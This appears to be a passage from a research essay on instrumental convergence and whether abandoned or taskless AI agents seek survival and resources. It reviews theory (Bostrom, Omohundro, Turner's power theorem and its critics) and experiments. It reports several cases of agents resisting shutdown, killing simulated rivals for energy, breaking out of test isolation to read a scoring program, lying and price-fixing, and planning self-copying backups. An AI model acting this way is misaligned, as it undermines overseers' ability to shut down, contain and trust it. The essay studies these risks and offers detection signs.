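2. The agent's model of the world includes the agent itself, so it can work out that its own operation affects the goal.
3. Staying in operation and gaining resources would make the agent more likely to achieve the goal.
4. So the agent will try to stay in operation and gain resources.

Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to survive depends on the agent having a goal that extends into the future. An agent that still exists next year can do more to achieve that goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Its reason is to ensure that the goal continues to be pursued, which may not require any particular machine. Software that can copy itself has little reason to care which copy runs, so an agent might accept the shutdown of one copy while trying to keep another running.

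Omohundro argues that self-improvement would lead a system to build a model of itself. A better algorithm would help the system with everything it does afterwards, but a botched change could damage its goals, so a capable system would study itself closely before making any changes. Today's language models can learn from their training text, without studying themselves, that programs stop when nobody pays for the server.

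*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) notes that the chess robot needs resources such as computing power, and could use money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom expects a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human, to find uses for almost unlimited resources. It could use them to run faster and longer and to build backups and defenses. But he allows that an agent might not find more resources worth the effort if it has no easy way to get them or faces competitors as strong as itself.

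Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge, like hunger. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. The thesis requires only this kind of practical reason, so evidence that an AI system doesn't fear being switched off wouldn't count against it.

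### Where the argument breaks down in each case

With the idle server, the argument never starts, because there is no goal.

The forgotten agent's goal extends only a few minutes ahead. Each run starts with the same instructions and ends when the agent sends the email. Tomorrow's report depends on the timer, the login and the company's payments, but the agent can finish today's without considering any of them. If asked, the model could probably explain that the reports will stop when the login stops working. Its task doesn't require that knowledge, so it does nothing to keep itself running.

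Whether running on becomes the pursuit of a dangerous goal depends heavily on what the manager wrote. Suppose she had told the agent to make sure the report went out every morning, whatever happened, and had let it keep notes between runs. Its goal would then extend over years, and a warning that its login was about to expire would give it a reason to find another one. That one careless phrase would meet most of the argument's conditions, even though the agent would still be collecting prices for nobody, with the same model and tools.

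The trading agent comes closer to pursuing a dangerous goal. Its dead owner told it to make money, and it can keep doing so only if it keeps running. It is less clear whether the agent understands this. It may pay its server bill because of a fixed rule, much as a bank carries out a standing order. If the hosting company announced that it was closing, an agent with only the rule would keep paying until the payments failed, while one that understood why the bill mattered would look for another host.

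The resisting agent rewrote its operator's shutdown script, so it appears to have connected staying on with something it was trying to do. That task could be very small. If the agent was halfway through sorting a folder of photographs, its instruction to finish would explain the edit, just as unfinished tasks may explain much of the resistance in the shutdown experiments. It would have no use for extra money or servers, and it would have no reason to resist a shutdown once it had sorted the folder.

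### Tasks that end and tasks that don't

An agent told to file one report gains nothing by running on after filing it. Even before then, gathering resources would often be a mistake. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or develop advanced technology would delay the milk.

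But an agent may not stop even if its task has an end. Bostrom considers an agent that has made the 32 paperclips it had to make. It can't be certain that it counted correctly, so it checks, and then checks again. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never stops. It would even have a reason to acquire more resources for further tests.

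The same could happen with the report. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it filed the report correctly, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence to 99.9%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. The second raises it to 99.99%, a gain of 0.09. If each check carries a penalty equal to 0.1 points of confidence, the agent checks once and stops. With no penalty, it keeps checking forever. The user's departure doesn't change this calculation, but a user who had stayed might have ended the checking by saying thank you and closing the window.

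Open-ended tasks differ in how much they require of an agent. Writing a report every morning has no end date, but it will need no more computing power in ten years than it does now. An agent told to keep revenue above costs can also do so indefinitely without growing. An agent told to keep revenue rising has a harder task, because each increase raises the next target. If the target is 5% growth a month, an agent that starts by earning $1,000 a month would need to earn about $18,700 a month after five years. It would probably need more capital, customers or computing power eventually.

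A human sales manager may have the same instruction, but she knows her employer doesn't want her to break the law or bankrupt the suppliers, and she can ask if she is unsure how far to go. An agent that has outlived its owner has nobody to ask, and nobody to tell it that it has earned enough. The loss of users therefore removes the usual way of correcting a badly worded goal, though it isn't what makes this goal dangerous.

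### What an agent would need to be dangerous

An agent could fit every step of the argument and still be too weak to matter. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes three properties of the kind of system whose power-seeking would worry him.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain from having power over people and its surroundings. A chess engine beats every human and looks many moves ahead, but it lacks advanced capability in this sense because winning at chess brings little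 power, and it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board.

The forgotten agent plans only a little, when it decides which page to open next. It doesn't use any understanding of power, and collecting prices gives it no power. The trading agent plans over longer periods and may understand that money buys influence. Whether it has advanced capability depends on how well it trades, and an agent that loses $50 a week does not have it. But if its owner had set it to always use the newest model, it could become more capable every few months after her death without anyone deciding that it should.

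*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the six claims in Carlsmith's larger argument. Carlsmith argues that by 2070, people will be able to build such systems at a reasonable cost and will have strong incentives to do so. Building systems with the intended goals will be much harder than building systems with unintended goals that still look attractive to use. Some systems with unintended goals will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that would be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

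None of these claims depends on a system having no users. If anything, the incentive to build these systems comes from people who want to use them. A system with a million customers could meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, and a group of abandoned agents that are still running might meet none.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove mathematically part of what Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states and collects a reward for each state it visits. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward in total.

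Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, whatever its goal turns out to be:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onward, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over possible ways of assigning rewards to states. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent gets more patient.

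For example, suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down stays in that state forever and gets its reward, which averages 1/2, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead choose which of two states to stay in, it picks the better one. The better of two random rewards averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 9/10.

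Suppose an agent has to choose between shutting down and entering the room, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in any of six ways. A very patient agent goes wherever it can settle in the best state, and in four of the six arrangements that state is in the room. The theorem shows more generally that when the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, and the agent can't get to either side by another route, the larger side is optimal under at least as many arrangements. Shutdown leads only to itself, so it tends to be optimal under fewer arrangements than the alternative.

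The trading agent faces a similar choice each time its server contract comes up for renewal. If the contract lapses, the agent can do nothing more, whereas renewing it leaves the agent many options for the next month. The theorem would give someone who knew nothing about the agent's goal some reason to expect it to renew. But the theorem applies to perfectly optimal agents in a finite world, and it gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues do not address when real systems might seek power on a large scale, and they left the step from optimal policies to trained ones for later work.

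Thorstad raises a problem with counting states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem favors entering it over any of the rooms. With 99 states, Dreamland's power in the example above would be 0.99. If agents behaved this way, their designers could make them safe by giving them a Dreamland to enter. If a sensible agent would instead notice that 99 ways of counting sheep are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

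Thorstad also objects that an agent doesn't acquire its goals by having someone shuffle them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Similarly, training may make some goals far more likely than others, however many arrangements are possible.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) partly answers the complaint about shuffling. They count only the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and show that under some simplifying assumptions the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This leaves open whether an agent would see the states the way the mathematician drew them, the question Dreamland raises.

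### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Gallow disputes a different part of the reasoning, the assumption that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. Whether an agent pursues something useful also depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives. People who say that an AI system "will be incentivized" to gain resources have often shown only that the resources would be useful to it.

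Gallow tests the harder claim by imagining a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asking what it would be rational for it to do. He finds that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires from changing, and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival or gaining resources. Wanting more choices can coincide with wanting to survive in a particular decision, but the two aren't the same.

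Thorstad points out that money would help him, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few of the people who do pursue money or power want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that power is useful or that agents sometimes seek it. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner and colleagues' theorem establishes this. An agent whose goal is to save the whales, for example, might seek the power to do so without trying to disempower humanity.

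Tarsney defends a more limited version of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so it is left with one lottery. An agent that survives can get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. Its best option is therefore at least as good if it survives and may be better, so an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose survival.

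Tarsney admits that this involves some idealization, which fits the trading agent poorly. If that agent stays on and does nothing, server bills gradually empty its wallet, whereas shutting down preserves the money. An agent with the goal of leaving as much money as possible to its owner's children might therefore do better by shutting down than by trading at a loss. The idealization fits the forgotten agent better, because the company pays the bills and the agent loses nothing by waiting.

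Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. The proof holds for three or more outcomes. For example, suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and face equal chances of the other three, or raise the chance of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers to rule the disaster out, because that guarantees a good result, while the other option gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise its chance, since 1/2 is better than 1/3. Whichever option a measure ranks as giving more power, it fails to predict one of these choices.

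Predictions get easier as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Because absolute power makes almost every goal easier to achieve, Tarsney expects most agents that maximize expected utility to find it tempting, unless they can already expect a very good outcome without it or the downsides of seeking it are very large. In a world more like the present one, where even the strongest agents can't hope for absolute power and trying to get it is risky, he thinks we may be able to infer relatively little from convergence. He adds that exact probabilities hardly matter in the most extreme case, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

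Other critics object to more specific parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't neglecting the means to any goal it still has. If so, a long-abandoned agent may have no rational grounds for resisting new instructions, though it might resist them anyway. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the frightening conclusions.

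These objections mainly weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome for an agent we know nothing about. People who find an abandoned agent usually know more, because they can read its instructions, look up its permissions and see how much money it has. An instruction to keep increasing revenue by any means is a bad sign whether or not most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power. But training may have given the model tendencies that aren't in its instructions, so what the agent has done is often better evidence.

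### Why some researchers study only power-seeking

Researchers who assess the evidence on loss of control also have to decide whether to consider only systems that pursue goals. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a developer's failure to reliably predict or steer what a system does, a definition that could include an AI system that is merely erratic and pursues nothing. But they restrict their review to systems that seek power, meaning those that gather resources, preserve themselves and resist interference because doing so helps with some other objective.

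They chose this focus because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable, and they consider its consequences the most severe and the least reversible. They also leave out passive loss of control. This is a sensible way to limit a review, but it means that their conclusions about self-preservation or deception aren't evidence about whether a system like the forgotten agent is dangerous. An administrator who has just found an unknown process still has to work out which kind it is.

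### Signs that an agent is pursuing a goal

Omohundro and Bostrom used their arguments about convergence to predict what very capable agents would do. The following signs to look for in an agent's logs are based on those arguments, but neither writer proposed them as a guide for administrators.

An agent may find a way around obstacles. Omohundro predicted that a system with reason to modify itself would "treat any barriers as problems to solve". A program that simply runs on reports an error when its password stops working, and perhaps tries again an hour later. An agent that searches old emails for someone else's password is doing more than running on. But people buy agents because they get around obstacles, and a coding agent that can't install one package is supposed to try another. So it matters whether the obstacle was accidental or a deliberate restriction, and whether the agent could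 tell. If the log shows that the agent read a notice saying the IT department had revoked its access and then used a different account, a harmless explanation is hard to find.

An agent may also gather more than its running costs require. Suppose the trading agent needs $170 a week for its server and model calls. A reserve of $2,210 would cover thirteen weeks, which is prudent. A balance of $2 million would show only that the agent trades well, since making money is its job, though the same balance would look suspicious in an agent that collects prices. It is therefore better to compare what an agent holds with what its task and running costs together require. A trading agent that acquires administrator's rights on machines it doesn't trade from has more than it needs for either, as does a price agent with any savings at all.

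A third sign is preparation for interruptions that haven't happened. Bostrom mentions backups and defenses, and *Rational agents have universal drives* predicts that systems would spread copies of themselves over a wide area so that losing one mattered less. An agent whose task ends this afternoon has little use for such precautions, so taking them suggests a goal that extends beyond the task. The agent's instructions matter here, because a careful owner may have ordered the backups. Copies that the agent made on its own initiative are stronger evidence, especially if it made them after reading that an audit was coming.

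The forgotten agent would show none of these signs in a year of logs, but a far more dangerous agent might not show any either. Bostrom warns that an agent could cooperate while that served its goal, then abruptly change its behavior once something else served it better. The signs are therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it, and an administrator who finds none should still check what the agent could do with its permissions.

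### When the signs disagree

An agent may show one of these signs clearly and another not at all. Suppose a laboratory tests the hacking abilities of a group of agents and isolates them from one another. The agents find a way to exchange messages anyway, and some of them break into the computers of an outside company. Their messages suggest that they broke in mainly to learn how the test's scoring program works.

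These agents clearly got around obstacles. Their isolation was a deliberate restriction, and the company they broke into had no part in the test.

It is harder to say whether they have gathered more than they need. Access to another company's computers far exceeds what an agent needs to keep running. But these agents are looking for information that could help with their current task. Tarsney treats information as a kind of power, because an agent that knows more can always choose at least as well as before. By that standard the agents are seeking power, though the same kind that a student seeks by asking what will be on the exam.

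The agents have done nothing to prepare for an interruption. An agent can try to find out how a scoring program works without trying to keep itself running until next week. The agents' goal is narrow and the test will end, so they don't fit the long-term pursuit of survival and resources that Omohundro and Bostrom described. A short-term goal can still be dangerous. Gallow's superintelligence has no reason to hoard resources when it goes out for milk, but it might break a shop window if the door was locked.

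These agents also still have a user, the laboratory, which set their task, pays for their computing and wants the results. An administrator who waited for all three signs, or who looked only among systems that had lost their users, would miss these agents.

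## What AI agents do when nobody gives them a task

The price-report agent and the trading agent still have instructions to follow, though the people around them are gone. An owner could also leave an agent running with no task, or with an instruction so vague that the agent has to choose what to do. In experiments with such agents, most have done nothing useful, repeated themselves or begun projects of their own. Some have worked to keep themselves running, but mainly where the researchers had made survival part of the set-up.

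### A folder of files and no instructions

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to folders that imitated the records of four public services, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. Each folder contained unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision. The agent could read and write files, run simple programs, or choose an action called "finish". Nobody sent it messages, and only the agent changed the files. The prompt was "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task", or an invitation to explore and decide what to do. They ran each combination of model, folder and prompt 15 times, for a total of 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns each.

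In 80.3% of those runs, the agent wrote nothing and carried on until it reached the turn or time limit. Nearly all the agents opened the records, but much of their activity was repetition. One Mistral model was still rereading the introductory file on its fiftieth turn. Only 2.7% of runs ended with the agent choosing to finish after reading at least five files and writing nothing. The typical agent therefore neither did the work nor stopped, although a single command would have ended the run, and an owner would have paid for every turn. This is the closest laboratory equivalent of a system that simply keeps running.

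In the other runs, the agent wrote at least one file. These files contained only filler in 6.3% of all runs, accurate material in 9.3%, and claims that contradicted the records in 1.4%. The model mattered more than the prompt. Google's Gemma 3 12B never produced anything, while the Swiss model Apertus 8B produced something in 90% of its runs, most of it filler.

Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents tested the limits of their surroundings in only 0.7% of turns, mostly when reasoning about program components they weren't allowed to load. The behavior was more common in an earlier experiment with the same models and an almost empty folder, at 0.87 turns per run compared with 0.34. An abandoned agent's surroundings may also empty out as people stop sending it things, so good behavior while it is in use doesn't guarantee good behavior afterward.

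The idle figure probably overstates how passive these agents would be in real use. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. Most of the models were also small or dated from 2025, and a stronger model left without a task may do more work and more damage. When Kozachek and Srivastava added a prompt to look at the files and see what needed doing, they had to replace Claude Sonnet 4 with the newer Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 worked on some of the unfinished business in 87% of its runs, compared with 3.1% for the other nine models. It also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs.

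### Agents that could not stop

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested agents that could not end their own runs. Each time an agent completed a response, his program restarted it with its full history and a private note it had written to itself. He told each agent in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, but had to choose what to explore. The agent could store memories and send messages to an operator, who answered when asked. Szeider ran six leading models of the time three times each, with ten cycles per run.

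The agents found something to do in all 18 runs. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. OpenAI's o3, for example, invented a variation on an algorithm that imitates ants' scent trails, wrote a program to test it, and spent the last cycle looking for bugs in code it could not run. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, incorrectly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the remaining seven, the agents philosophized about their own nature. The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

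No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session, but the setup weakens this evidence. The agents' tools could only store notes and send messages, so they had few ways to prolong their operation. They were also told in the prompt that they would restart after every response, so they had no reason to expect an end.

Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other for the model's system card (2025), the safety report published with it. The conversations began with a minimal prompt, such as a statement that the copies had complete freedom. Over 200 conversations of 30 turns, the copies almost always turned to consciousness, then to mutual gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. Some conversations dwindled into emoji or blank messages. Anthropic said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. A plausible explanation is that each copy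 amplified whatever the other had just written, so a slight shared tendency grew with every turn. The conversations show how far a model can drift when no human changes the subject, but the drift did not help the copies stay in operation.

### An agent that thought its business had closed

An agent with a clear task can also end up without one by deciding that the task is over. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine over a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist, and sent an email announcing that the business had closed because of a "complete system failure".

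The simulation had no procedure for closing a business, so the daily fee continued. The model emailed a protest about unauthorized fees after termination, and later tried to report them to the FBI as a crime. When the program sent its routine message telling it to continue with the mission, the model replied that the mission could no longer continue.

The agent tried to shut the business down and couldn't, whereas an agent that wanted to survive would have tried to keep it open. A forgotten agent might also end up running against its own judgment if it decided that its work was over but its timer kept restarting it. The useful remedy would be to let the agent end its own schedule.

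Newer models break down less often but cause other problems. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. The model also lied to a customer about a refund and, in a version with competing machines, organized price-fixing. Its prompt had told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so it was pursuing an assigned goal. Some agents still struggle to run vending machines. In *AutoVend* (2026), a separate benchmark where each restocking requires a paid visit, four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules.

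### Agents that need energy to continue

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a simulated grid where they needed energy to keep running. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and each food source supplied 50. An agent could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. The researchers gave the agents no goal in the prompt, but told them they would die if their energy ran out.

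In the harshest test, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The researchers don't state how many trials they ran, but the averages and spreads they report for sharing match six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o would have attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would have about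 an 8% chance of arising, according to a standard exact test. The result is suggestive, but six trials are too few to establish what any one model tends to do.

Another experiment told the agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid, a task that could conflict with survival. In some runs the route was safe, and in others it crossed poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both conditions.

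Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But the three models that always obeyed scored only 6.7 for progress northward through the poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, probably because their agents died on the way. If so, the agents that refused didn't give up any chance of fetching the treasure, since they would have died before reaching it.

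### Agents with real bills

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) moved from simulation to the open internet, where they ran six agents for about twelve weeks. The agents used OpenClaw and models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They had no assigned tasks. Each had a budget for its model calls, and the researchers treated running out of money as death.

OpenClaw's standard instructions worked against the experiment because they defined the agent as having no independent goals and barred it from pursuing self-preservation, replication, resources or power. In late April, Masumori and colleagues deleted that clause and described each agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of messages that agents sent without a recent prompt from anyone then rose steeply. The researchers made several other changes during the run, and they acknowledge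 that they can't separate behavior that emerged on its own from what they had written into the prompt.

One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another, called sami, wrote essays and built a game. To keep running, the agents also saved money, looked for income, and created a protocol called Escape Pod. It lets an encrypted copy of an agent move to another machine only after the group agrees that the agent's host machine has died. The protocol prepares for an interruption that hasn't happened. Whether it would become resistance depends on whether the group would treat a deliberate shutdown as a death. Masumori and colleagues observed no attempts to escape containment, though people monitored the agents throughout and could halt any of them.

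None of the agents earned enough to cover its running costs. They began with $600 and no further support, but from 9 May the researchers gave them a basic income of $15 a day to keep them running. On about the 85th day, a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5, which the researchers call the first income an agent earned outside any task they had assigned. Sami appears to be the blogger samiopenlife, who claimed $50 in earnings by day 79. Masumori and colleagues concluded that a model that is good at solving the problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems it could solve to keep itself running.

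On Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the Phala Network created in 2024, each agent had a wallet and social media accounts, and issued its own cryptocurrency to pay for its operation. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two "children" once the total value of its currency reached a threshold, at one point $500,000, while weaker agents died out. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the system as a field experiment in evolution. According to Hu and Fangting's summary of that study, some agents survived and others went extinct under market pressure, some exploited quirks of the platform, and descendants came to behave differently from one another. Exposure to social media was enough to make their ideologies diverge.

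This is better evidence of drift than of a will to survive. The creators built reproduction into the rules, and an agent could meet the threshold only if people bought its currency. Some may have bought it because they liked the idea of AI agents that reproduce. But the drift is relevant to the dead woman's trading agent, which could also change its behavior over the years in response to what it read, without anyone noticing.

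### Schedules, people and initiative on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents there soon debated their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. To assess whether the posts showed what agents do among themselves, researchers had to work out who or what had caused them.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent at odd moments. He measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation:

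CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li classified AI agents by how regularly they posted, using the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between their posts. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a CoV of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a CoV above 1.4. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the first group and 54.8% in the second. Li also traced six viral phenomena and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

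Li used an outage to check the method. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that people were paying attention to the agents with irregular timing.

Li's method probably undercounts agents that ran on their own. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts each time with a fixed probability p, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its wake-ups therefore has a CoV of 0.71, which puts it in Li's ambiguous middle group even if nobody has touched it for weeks. Random skipping alone can't push the CoV above 1, but failures and bursts of activity can. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific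 Research* (2026) cites another analysis, by Eziz, in which Moltbook's four-hour schedule didn't show up reliably in the timing of posts.

An agent that posts on a regular schedule isn't necessarily acting on its own initiative either. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an agent joining Moltbook installed a file with instructions to add the site to its recurring checklist. It then fetched instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed them, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) also followed a routine. Each went through its seven steps about 400 times in a week, and the researchers restarted failed sessions by hand. An agent like this could keep posting for years after its owner died, but it would still be following written instructions.

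OpenClaw agents show little initiative without a task list. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that its agents very rarely acted on their own and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Most of the apparently independent actions involved a person who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or triggered a wake-up. OpenClaw's standard text for scheduled wake-ups, which *MacAgentBench* (2026) reproduces, also discourages initiative with the instruction "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats."

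Some developers want agents to find their own work when nobody gives them a task. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) starts an unsupervised session when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It then picks its own tasks from built-in routines for inspecting the computer and improving itself, though its rules forbid payments, publishing and destructive changes. If the user never came back, the condition for starting a session would remain met permanently.

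### What the researchers put into the experiments

The agents worked to stay in operation chiefly where somebody had given them a reason to.

| Study | What the set-up supplied | What agents mostly did | Effort to stay in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozachek and Srivastava | Unfinished work and a way to stop | Reread files | None reported |
| Szeider | Automatic restarts and an instruction to explore | Pursued projects or studied themselves | None |
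| Masumori and Ikegami | Limited energy and a rule about death | Foraged; some attacked when starving | Yes, in some models |
| Masumori and colleagues | A budget and an identity as artificial life | Wrote, made music and sent messages | Yes, including plans for backups |
| Hu and Rong | A market and a rule for reproduction | Issued currency and produced successors | Built into the rules |

No experiment can leave a model entirely without a task, because it needs some input to run. Even a message that says "continue" is a small task, and developers train models to respond helpfully to messages. Researchers can vary the wording to see whether the results change. For the nine models that Kozachek and Srivastava could compare directly, the share of runs with each outcome changed by no more than two percentage points when they replaced the open-ended prompts with the one about seeing what needed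 doing. The widespread idling is therefore unlikely to be caused by one particular phrase, although the rates for individual models did change with the wording.

A need for energy gives an agent a goal more directly. An agent that knows only how it gains energy and that it dies when its energy reaches zero can reasonably infer that it is supposed to stay above zero, as a person would with an unfamiliar board game. Omohundro's argument, by contrast, is about a system that seeks survival because survival helps it achieve another goal. A better test of his argument would give an agent a long, harmless job and let it discover, without any mention of death, that its funding will run out before it can finish. The shutdown experiments come closer to this than the energy simulation, because their models had math problems to complete.

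Models may also be imitating what they have read. Their training text is full of people struggling to survive and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb survival reasoning from human writing, and Szeider attributes his agents' self-examination to training data. Imitation can still do harm, because an agent imitating a story can make real copies of itself. But if models are imitating stories, their behavior should depend heavily on whether the situation resembles those stories. This explanation fits GPT-4o, whose attacks dropped sharply after one sentence about a game, better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose attack rate did not change.

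For the same reason, what a model writes about its own inner life is poor evidence of a wish to continue. Szeider asked all six models to rate the agents' conscious experience from 1 to 10 based on their histories. GPT-5 and o3 gave their own histories a 1, while Gemini and Claude Sonnet gave theirs an average of 8.3. The same history could receive anything from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it.

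### How Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence

Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". Three of them separately scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study that failed any of these criteria counted as speculative, regardless of its result. A study that mostly received cautions counted as weakly plausible if it found the property and weakly implausible if it didn't.

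"Speculative" here means that the evidence on replication is inconclusive, not that replication is fanciful. Uuk and colleagues had only two studies of it, one weakly in favor and one weakly against. The evidence on self-preservation leaned in favor, but it came from few studies or narrow experiments. They also warn that their selection of studies probably favored striking positive results, because null results attract less attention. For example, an agent that threatens its supervisor is more likely to make the news than one that rereads the same file for fifty turns.

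Most of the models in Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment, like those in the review, date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the experiment updates these ratings less than its date suggests. The OpenLife agents ran on newer models, but in a set-up built around survival.

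## How harm could arise without a dangerous goal

Suppose a thousand people each set up an agent to earn money online, give it $500 and forget about it. A year later, most of the agents have run out of money. Those still running either covered their costs or lost money slowly. If sending spam helped an agent cover its costs, spammers will make up a larger share of the remaining agents than of the original thousand. This could happen without any owner asking for spam or any agent thinking about staying in operation.

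This argument is about which agents remain, so it can apply even if none of them has any interest in surviving. It differs from instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what an agent has reason to do. A related argument about whole economies is that automated firms might keep producing while people lose influence over what gets made.

### Variation, inheritance and survival

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases the first argument on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection:

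1. Variation: the agents differ, for example in their goals, their knowledge or how well they plan.
2. Retention, or inheritance: later agents resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some kinds of agent spread faster or last longer than others.

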